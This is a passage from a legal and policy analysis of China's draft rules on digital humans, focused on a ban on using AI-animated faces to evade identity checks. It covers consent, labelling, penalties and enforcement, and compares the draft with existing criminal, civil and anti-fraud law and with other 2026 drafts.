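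The website could also be at fault. *Guangming Daily* describes a rule against providing services that can identify a specific person without that person's consent.

Much would depend on how the website collected consent. If it only asked customers to tick a box promising that everyone had agreed, someone with stolen pictures would tick it. If it instead asked each person to record their consent on camera, that would be another remote identity check, which an impostor might pass with a fake made elsewhere. But having to make a second fake for each face could nearly double the impostor's work.

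People may withdraw their consent, and Duan and colleagues note that the provider must then deregister the digital human. CGTN adds that the provider must also delete the data unless another legal basis applies. This right could help a performer who has fallen out with an agency, but not people who never learn that a stranger has uploaded their identity cards. The consent rule also wouldn't stop an impostor who used a wholly invented face, because there would be nobody to ask for consent.

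### Why the label does little

Article 13 requires a prominent label containing the words "digital human" (数字人) in the area where the figure appears, for as long as it appears. Viewers can read the label, but it does not affect an automated check unless the software is designed to look for it.

The customer in the example would also have good reason to crop out the label. The website could place it across the face, but that would spoil the videos for customers who only wanted to see a grandparent smile.

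The visible label is still useful as evidence. Removing it would break Article 13 and make an innocent explanation less believable. If the label is left in place, it could also alert a bank employee who verifies customers by video.

Huang notes that digital humans must also follow the national rules on labelling AI-generated content, which, according to Biometric Update, require both visible and technical labels. A technical label, like the hidden label in the Beijing police's proposed standard, could help an identity check only if the tool used to make the digital human added it.

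The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has also proposed a compulsory standard that would give each digital human in commercial or public use its own identity code, according to Huanqiu's news report *工信部拟制定标准规范数字人身份标识* (January 2026). Officials could use the code to trace whoever was responsible for a livestream host that broke the rules, but someone making face videos for the black market would have no reason to register them.

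### Penalties under Article 24

CTILS describes three levels of penalty.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline |
| Refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances | Suspension of services and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Danger to citizens' life and health, with harmful consequences | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

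The highest penalty level would rarely apply to the evasion ban, because impersonating someone in a face check usually endangers money or accounts, not life and health. In most cases, the largest possible fine would therefore be 100,000 yuan (about US$14,600), half the overall maximum.

The lowest level suits a careless company that can improve its monitoring. The Beijing police guide shows how a similar rule worked under the older Cybersecurity Law. Operators that neglected their security duties without causing harm received a warning and an order to correct the problem. Police fined them only if they disobeyed the order, broke the rules again or caused serious consequences.

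Ordering an impostor to correct the violation makes little sense, since there is no proper way to pass an identity check as someone else. The CAC could fine an impostor for a first offence only if it treated the circumstances as serious. A month's suspension could cost a legitimate website far more than the fine, while a criminal gang could switch to another tool.

The Jiaozhou group illegally made more than 600,000 yuan, over six times the usual maximum fine of 100,000 yuan. That fine would equal 1.25 yuan for each of the 80,000 accounts the group sold, compared with reported prices of 20 to 50 yuan per account.

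A seller who thinks only about money and expects no other punishment will stop if the expected fine exceeds the gain. The chance of a fine therefore has to be higher than:

gain / fine

| Who pays | Gain | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jiaozhou group, fined once | 600,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | Impossible, even at 100% |
| Eight Jiaozhou members, fined separately | 600,000 yuan | 800,000 yuan | 75% |
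| The higher-earning Shanghai defendant | 10,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | 10% |

The fines could deter a small seller if detection were fairly common, but not a large group that expected to be fined only once. If another law also let officials confiscate the gains, a single fine could in theory deter the Jiaozhou group, but only if its members expected at least an 86% chance of being caught. Prison, which the Jiaozhou defendants received, is a much stronger threat.

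Mondaq reports that the draft allows heavier penalties where other laws provide for them, and suggests telecommunications and consumer protection laws as possible examples. It also says the police are likely to be involved in some cases. CTILS's outline of Article 24 does not mention other laws. It is therefore unclear whether the draft would require the CAC to refer crimes to the police or only leave the police free to act.

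The difference would have mattered little in Jiaozhou, where police found the group themselves, but would matter more if a website or a CAC inspector discovered the misuse first.

### Where enforcement could fail

The provider's duties don't help enforce the ban against people who run the software on their own computers, because no company monitors their work, keeps logs or can cut off their access. Even if the CAC interpreted the ban broadly enough to cover these people, it would have to find them through the accounts they opened, the advertisements they placed or the personal data they bought.

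Officials may have legal authority over services on foreign servers but no practical way to use it. Two other drafts would strengthen that authority. Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's revised internet regulation provides for action against crimes committed through internet services inside or outside China. Article 2 of a draft cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), would hold foreign organisations and individuals liable if they serve users in China and violate the law in ways that harm Chinese interests.

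Neither provision would give an inspector in Qingdao access to a foreign company's logs. A foreign company with no staff or property in China might also ignore a fine. The CAC could more easily punish customers in China, but it would have to identify them without the company's help.

Virtual currency, which most of the Jiaozhou group's customers used, also hides the trade. Payments can show how much a seller made, which would help prove that the circumstances were serious, and they can lead investigators to the buyers. The website in the example would have no record of these payments, because its customer could pay for an ordinary subscription and sell the videos elsewhere. A pattern of uploads might reveal that something was wrong, but not how large the business was.

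Technical supporters may know even less. A company that rents computing power to the website can see how much the website uses, but not necessarily whose faces it is processing. The developer of the animation software may never receive the pictures if the website runs the software on its own servers. CTILS reports that providers must sign agreements with technical supporters and users, setting out their duties on content security and data. Such an agreement could require the website to report misuse and let the developer withdraw its software, but the developer would still depend on the website's reports.

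Article 21 would require providers and technical supporters to file details of their algorithms with the authorities if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise society. Huang notes that local internet offices apply this test broadly. Filing would help officials identify services to inspect. A website that makes short clips for private customers might still escape the requirement. Even if it filed, a description of its algorithm would not reveal how customers use the clips.

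The industry is also too large for officials to inspect closely. Huanqiu puts the number of related companies in China at more than 1.14 million. Police reported just over 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026. At that rate, inspecting each company once would take about 950 years. Many of them probably pose little risk, but the industry's size helps explain why the draft relies on providers to watch their customers and on the public to complain.

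### How to divide the duties

In the CTILS analysis, Xiangxiang Ma criticises the draft's "one-size-fits-all" approach. Large platforms already have monitoring software and human reviewers, but the same requirements could hold back small companies. Ma recommends stricter duties for large commercial services than for individuals making personal creative projects, and cites as a model the European Union's Digital Services Act, which varies platforms' duties by user numbers and impact.

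The criticism is fair about the list of duties but leaves out some flexibility in how much providers must do. By Ma's own account, Article 15 requires technical capacity and staff in proportion to the scale of the business. A small website could therefore employ one trained reviewer where a large platform needed hundreds. The small website would still need the same kinds of systems, which can be a heavy fixed cost for a company with few customers.

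Duan and colleagues report that the CAC's AI companion rules require a security assessment once a service has a million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. A similar threshold would work badly for the evasion ban. A website with 50 customers could do great harm if all of them were making videos to pass face checks, while a popular cartoon-avatar app might do almost none.

Grading services by risk would therefore work better. Chen, the Nankai University scholar, proposes licences and full audits for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial transactions, with lighter supervision for entertainment and basic customer service. But the operator of the website in the example would call it entertainment, which could qualify it for lighter supervision. For this ban, the grades should depend on what a tool can do, especially whether it can produce a realistic video of a real person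 from a single photograph.

Ma also wants duties to vary by role. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) similarly proposes that the AI companion rules set separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

Supporters of the draft worry more about companies blaming one another. Du Cuilan, of the national computer emergency response centre, told *Guangming Daily* that covering each stage, from creating a digital human to spreading its content, would help hold everyone involved accountable. Yu Xun, the law professor, told China Media Group that the draft would turn users from consumers of technology into people who share responsibility for it. Yu pointed to users' duties when handling data, publishing content and labelling digital humans.

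Their argument is convincing for ordinary commercial use. If a shop's avatar makes a false claim, the shop, the avatar company and the livestream platform could blame one another, and clear duties would make that harder. The argument is weaker for identity fraud, because the user is usually the offender. Officials can't rely on someone with 35 stolen identity cards to monitor risks, keep honest logs and label the results. Those duties would give officials more violations to punish afterwards, but would do little to prevent the fraud.

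Rules could meet both sides' concerns by giving every participant some responsibility and placing the heaviest duties on whoever can see and stop the misuse. In the example, that is the website, which has the pictures and the requested movements and can block downloads. The developer of the website's software should have to act on credible reports of abuse, but not search for pictures it never receives.

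The chain that Du and Yu describe leaves out the bank or platform whose identity check the video is meant to deceive. That company may be the only one able to detect the attack if the impostor made the fake on a private computer or a foreign website. None of the commentaries describes the draft as requiring such a company to make its identity check harder to fool.

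## What existing Chinese law already punishes

Even without the proposed evasion ban, Chinese courts have punished people for defeating identity checks with AI-made faces since at least 2022, when the Rugao court sentenced the three people who unlocked WeChat accounts. The Criminal Law has no offence of deceiving an identity check as such, so prosecutors rely on laws about four acts: obtaining someone's data, making the fake, getting past the check and using the account. The main penalties are listed below, as the national statutes stood in 2025.

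| Act | Main law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the data | Criminal Law, Article 253-1 | Up to 3 years in prison, or 3 to 7 in especially serious cases |
| Making the fake | Civil Code | An order to stop, an apology and damages |
| Defeating the check | Criminal Law, Article 285 | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 in especially serious cases |
| Defeating the check to open an account | Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, Articles 31 and 44 | Confiscation, a fine of up to ten times the gains, and up to 15 days' detention in serious cases |
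| Using the account to defraud | Criminal Law, Article 266 | Up to 3 years, rising to life for the largest sums |

### Obtaining the data

Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to sell, supply, steal or otherwise illegally obtain citizens' personal information when the circumstances are serious. Under a 2017 interpretation by the country's top court and top prosecutors, illegal gains of 5,000 yuan or more make the circumstances serious, and gains of 50,000 yuan or more make them especially serious. The number of records involved can also make the circumstances serious.

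The Jiaozhou court convicted eight people of this offence. Its longest sentence, five years, must have come from the higher sentencing range, which fits a group that made more than 600,000 yuan. The charge also helps prosecutors because they can count the records on a seized computer and don't have to prove what buyers did with the accounts.

The Personal Information Protection Law covers conduct that falls short of a crime. It treats biometric data as sensitive, so a company that relies on consent to handle someone's face data must get separate consent for it. Regulators can fine a company up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct a violation. In serious cases the limit is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. These fines are better suited to institutions that leak customer records than to individuals who buy them, such as an unemployed 20-year-old paying 5 yuan per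 record.

Ye Yongqing, the judge's assistant in the Hangzhou case, told China National Radio that biometric information should receive the strictest protection. Ye named the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and the newly amended Cybersecurity Law as sources of that protection, and said China was working on legislation specifically about AI.

### Making the face or voice

Making a fake face is mostly a civil matter. Wang Jun, a Beijing lawyer, told Legal Daily that the Civil Code forbids infringing a person's likeness rights by forging their image with information technology. The Code applies the same rules to voices. Wang said that a maker who uses the fake for fraud also risks prosecution.

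On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on how judges should apply these laws, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) ("Opinions on the lawful trial of disputes involving AI"). Under Article 4, people can sue anyone who uses AI to generate a recognisable digital figure of them without consent and then "uses, publishes" it. The Chinese text separates the two verbs with a list comma, which leaves some doubt about whether a claimant must show both. An impostor normally uses a fake face without publishing it, so requiring both would exclude typical identity fraud. The People's Daily Online commentary on the Hangzhou case mentions only use. Requiring only use is the more sensible reading, since a private fake can do as much damage as a public one.

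Article 4 protects voices at a slightly earlier stage. It lets a person sue over a recognisable synthetic voice trained on their recordings without consent, and does not mention use or publication. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), the Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in April 2024, in the country's first case of this kind, that recreating an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights.

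The opinions address biometric data less directly. Article 6 generally allows developers to train AI on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. Judges must consider how sensitive the information is, and developers need consent if the training would significantly affect the person. The rule offers little protection to an impostor who animates a stranger's profile photograph to pass a face check, because that is not training a model within reasonable limits, even if the photograph was public.

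The opinions offer victims two further remedies, but both depend on the victim knowing about the fake. Under Article 7, a generative AI provider becomes liable if it fails to act after the affected person sends a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. Article 8 covers injunctions. Si Yanli, a senior official in the court's research office, explained in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that a court can order users, platforms or AI providers to act before the harm becomes irreparable. Si gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video. That person may find the video online, but most people in the Jiaozhou group's 50,000 videos probably did not know the videos existed.

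The court's summary of all 24 articles mentions general provisions on punishing AI crime but no rule on identity checks. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, told the court's newspaper in *以人为本智能向善* (2026) that judges should punish deliberate crimes strictly but respect the principle that only conduct defined by law is criminal. The opinions therefore cannot create the missing offence.

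### What the rules on synthetic media require

The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2022 rules on synthetic media, officially called "deep synthesis", are the closest existing counterpart to the draft. Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis services for activities that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, including those that infringe other people's rights. It has no clause on evading identity checks, so a regulator who relied on it would first have to show that some other law prohibited what the impostor did.

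Providers must verify their users' real identities before letting them publish, review both what users put in and what the software produces, and keep logs. The operator of a website that animates photographs therefore already has to review the 35 identity cards in the earlier example. If the operator discovers "illegal and harmful information", Article 10 requires the operator to deal with it and report it to the CAC. Tools that generate or edit faces or voices also need a security assessment.

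However, a short video of a nodding face may not count as illegal information. Its content is not obscene, obviously false or politically sensitive, and the harm depends on how the customer uses it. A cautious provider would report 35 such videos anyway, but one that wanted to keep the customer could argue that Article 10 did not apply.

The consent rules are weaker than the draft's. Under Article 14, a provider that offers face or voice editing must prompt its user to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain their separate consent, but it doesn't have to confirm that the user did so. Article 22 sets no fines of its own and refers to other laws for penalties.

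The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, extend the duty to mark AI-made content. Xie, Ren and Zhou describe one kind of label that users can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms that distribute apps must check whether an app can generate AI content and whether it has the required labels.

These measures don't address evasion either. They require disclosure that a face is artificial, but they don't determine whether anyone may show it to a bank. Metadata is stored in the file rather than the picture, so it is lost when an impostor plays the file through a false camera feed. Article 18 of the synthetic-media rules does forbid deleting or hiding labels, and a violation could help prove bad intent after the police have found the file.

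### Defeating the check

Article 285 of the Criminal Law covers people who break into a computer system or use other technical means to take its data or control it illegally. The Shanghai prosecutors chose illegal control over illegally obtaining data. The choice did not affect the possible sentence, because both offences are in the same paragraph. Under a 2011 interpretation, either becomes a crime once the illegal gains reach 5,000 yuan, and both defendants had gained more than that.

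The charge of illegal control fits the two men's conduct imperfectly. They made a program give the wrong answer about one person at a time and never commanded it to do anything else. A defence lawyer could argue that someone who shows a doorman a forged pass has not taken control of the doorman. The prosecutors' best reply is that a technical trick made the platform's system do what the two men wanted, against its owner's wishes. The Huangpu court accepted the charge, but one district court's decision does not settle the question nationally.

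Article 280-1 is a closer analogy. It sets a maximum of a few months' detention for using a forged identity card, or somebody else's, where national rules require proof of identity. But it covers identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, and not moving pictures of faces.

The most directly relevant rule is outside the Criminal Law, in Article 31 of the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law. In force since December 2022, it forbids people to open phone, bank, payment or internet accounts by impersonating someone else. It also forbids trading such accounts illegally and helping with real-name verification. As worded, the article doesn't require the police to prove that anyone used the account for fraud. It applies whatever the technique, so it covers a cloned voice on the telephone as well as an animated photograph, whereas the proposed evasion ban, read literally, doesn't cover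 the voice.

The fines are much larger than those in the draft. Police confiscate the gains and add a fine of one to ten times that amount. If the gains are below 20,000 yuan, the fine can be up to 200,000 yuan. The fine on the Jiaozhou group's 600,000 yuan would be between 600,000 and 6 million yuan, compared with the draft's usual maximum of 100,000 yuan.

Because the police also take the gains, the chance of being caught that would deter a seller who thinks only about money is:

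gain / (gain + fine)

With a tenfold fine, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. With the smallest fine, equal to the gain, it is 50%.

Article 31 covers opening accounts or trading them, but not entering a stranger's existing account or approving a transfer from it. Article 285 can cover an intruder who takes data from the account, as the Hangzhou defendants did with delivery addresses. An intruder who only views the account and makes no money may not be committing a crime, though the police can briefly detain people for some computer intrusions too minor to prosecute.

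### Using the account

Fraud has the heaviest penalties. Criminal liability for online fraud generally starts at 3,000 yuan. The prison sentence is three to ten years from 30,000 yuan, and ten years to life from 500,000 yuan. In Wu's case, the gangs stole more than 50,000 yuan, which would carry three to ten years if prosecutors charged it as fraud. They might charge theft instead, since the victims did not choose to hand over the money. The sentencing ranges for theft are similar.

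Sellers who never defraud anyone may still be guilty of assisting cybercrime. Article 287-2 sets a maximum sentence of three years for providing technical support, advertising or payment services for a crime that the provider knows someone else is committing online. That knowledge can be hard to prove. Someone who advertises face videos to fraud gangs, as Wu did, can hardly deny it, but someone who sells a social media account for 30 yuan can claim to have thought that the buyer wanted more followers. Prosecutors can avoid that argument by using the law on personal information, which may be why that law featured in the Jiaozhou case.

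### Two drafts that would go further

Two other drafts from 2026 would cover much of the same conduct whether or not anyone used a digital human.

The Ministry of Public Security wrote the first, the draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, according to LexisNexis' *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026). A ministry's draft is an early stage in Chinese lawmaking. The national legislature must approve the law, and there is no sign yet that it has.

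The second is the CAC's revised regulation on internet information services. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that it would expand the existing regulation from 27 articles to 94. Comments on the latest version closed on 2 August 2026, and no final text appears to have been published.

| Conduct | Cybercrime draft | Internet services draft |
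|---|---|---|
| Registering in someone else's name | Articles 11 and 12 | Article 20 |
| Using a stranger's account | No specific rule | Article 20 |
| Trading accounts | Articles 11 and 12 | Article 26 |
| Unlocking a blocked account for someone | Article 12 | Possibly Article 20 |
| Supplying tools or technical help | Articles 14, 15 and 19 | Articles 20 and 30 |

Article 20 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's internet services draft comes closest to the evasion ban. It forbids using false identity information or someone else's, or illegally obtaining or using another person's account, to "evade real identity authentication", and it forbids giving technical support to people who do this. Unlike Article 30, which applies to those who knowingly help with other violations, this clause does not mention knowledge. A regulator might therefore use it against a developer who did not know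 what customers were doing, which seems too harsh unless the final text requires fault.

The cybercrime draft deals with the trade around fake identities in more detail. Article 12 would forbid "using false identity information" to obtain internet services, and holding large numbers of other people's accounts without good reason. It would also forbid technical help with unlocking accounts that a platform has lawfully blocked, which closely matches the Rugao business. Article 57 would impose the same fines for these acts as the anti-fraud law already does for account trading, so for many sellers the draft would make more acts punishable without raising the fines.

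Its rules on tools are less certain to cover software that fakes faces. Article 14 would ban making, selling or using tools for purposes such as bulk control of phone cards or bulk receipt of verification codes. It does not name face or voice generators, but provincial police could add to the banned tools any that are made specially for cybercrime or able to "evade regulatory systems". Software that animates family portraits doesn't fit that description well. Under Article 15, the police could instead require sellers of widely abused software to register it and record each buyer's real identity. That would be hard to apply to open-source tools, which people can download without buying them.

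Article 42 would require AI providers to detect and block users' illegal activity, keep records and report it to the authorities. It would thus add a duty to alert the police, which the accounts of the digital human draft do not mention. Providers that failed to comply could face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

The cybercrime draft would also impose duties on the companies whose checks impostors deceive. Article 16 would require banks, telecommunications companies and internet platforms to verify a user's identity again when an account showed abnormal activity. Those that failed to verify users properly would face the same fines, and Article 64 would let prosecutors sue them if their failures harmed large numbers of people. The duty is to verify the user's *real* identity, so a face scan that accepts an animated photograph does not fulfil it, though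 a platform could argue that carrying out the required scan was enough.

Article 25 is also clearer about security testers than the evasion ban is. It would allow authorised tests of computer networks if the testers reported them to the police five working days in advance.

### What the evasion ban would add

The ban arguably restates existing law. Police and courts used existing law to deal with the Rugao, Shanghai, Jiaozhou and Hangzhou defendants, and the anti-fraud law already forbids the main activity involved, passing real-name checks for other people. Chen, the Nankai University scholar, says the whole draft applies general principles from the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the rules on generative AI to digital humans in more detail. Chen means this as praise, since detailed rules are easier to follow.

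This reading is right for organised sellers. A group facing years in prison and a fine of ten times its gains has little reason to worry about another 100,000 yuan.

A better argument for the ban is that it would cover conduct too minor for a criminal court. Someone who charges 90 yuan to pass a face check has to serve 56 customers before reaching the 5,000-yuan threshold for illegal control. The anti-fraud law already lets the police fine that person for opening accounts, so the ban would mainly give the CAC a parallel power with smaller fines. It would add more where no account is opened, such as when an employee animates a colleague's photograph to clock them in for work, with the colleague's agreement. Nothing is stolen, and there is no unwilling victim who could sue over their likeness. The employer could discipline both employees, but it is hard to find a law under which an official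 could act. The ban would provide one if the employee used a digital human service offered to the public.

Such cases are real but minor gaps in existing law. Dealing with employees who arrive late would be an odd main purpose for a national rule on biometric fraud.

The ban could matter more as a duty that applies before anyone proves a loss. Fraud requires a sum of money, the personal information offence requires serious circumstances, and a civil claim requires someone whose rights were infringed. The ban as quoted requires none of these because it covers the act itself, so officials would not have to wait for a victim to complain.

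This argument is only partly convincing for impostors, because the anti-fraud law already applies when someone opens an account under a false identity, even before any loss. It is much stronger for providers. Existing rules require the photo-animation website to look for illegal information, and a video of a nodding face may not be illegal information. Once a regulation names evading face checks as a forbidden use, the website can no longer treat videos of 35 strangers nodding as harmless. It would have to act when it discovered the misuse, perhaps before the customer had opened any accounts.

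The ban would mostly restate existing law for impostors, add a modest penalty for some minor conduct, and give providers a clearer duty to intervene. Even that duty might add little, depending on which draft becomes law first. If the cybercrime draft did, its Article 42 would already require AI providers to stop and report illegal use, and Article 20 of the internet services draft would cover most evasion of real-name checks by any technique. If the digital human draft came first, it could fill the gap until the other two took effect.
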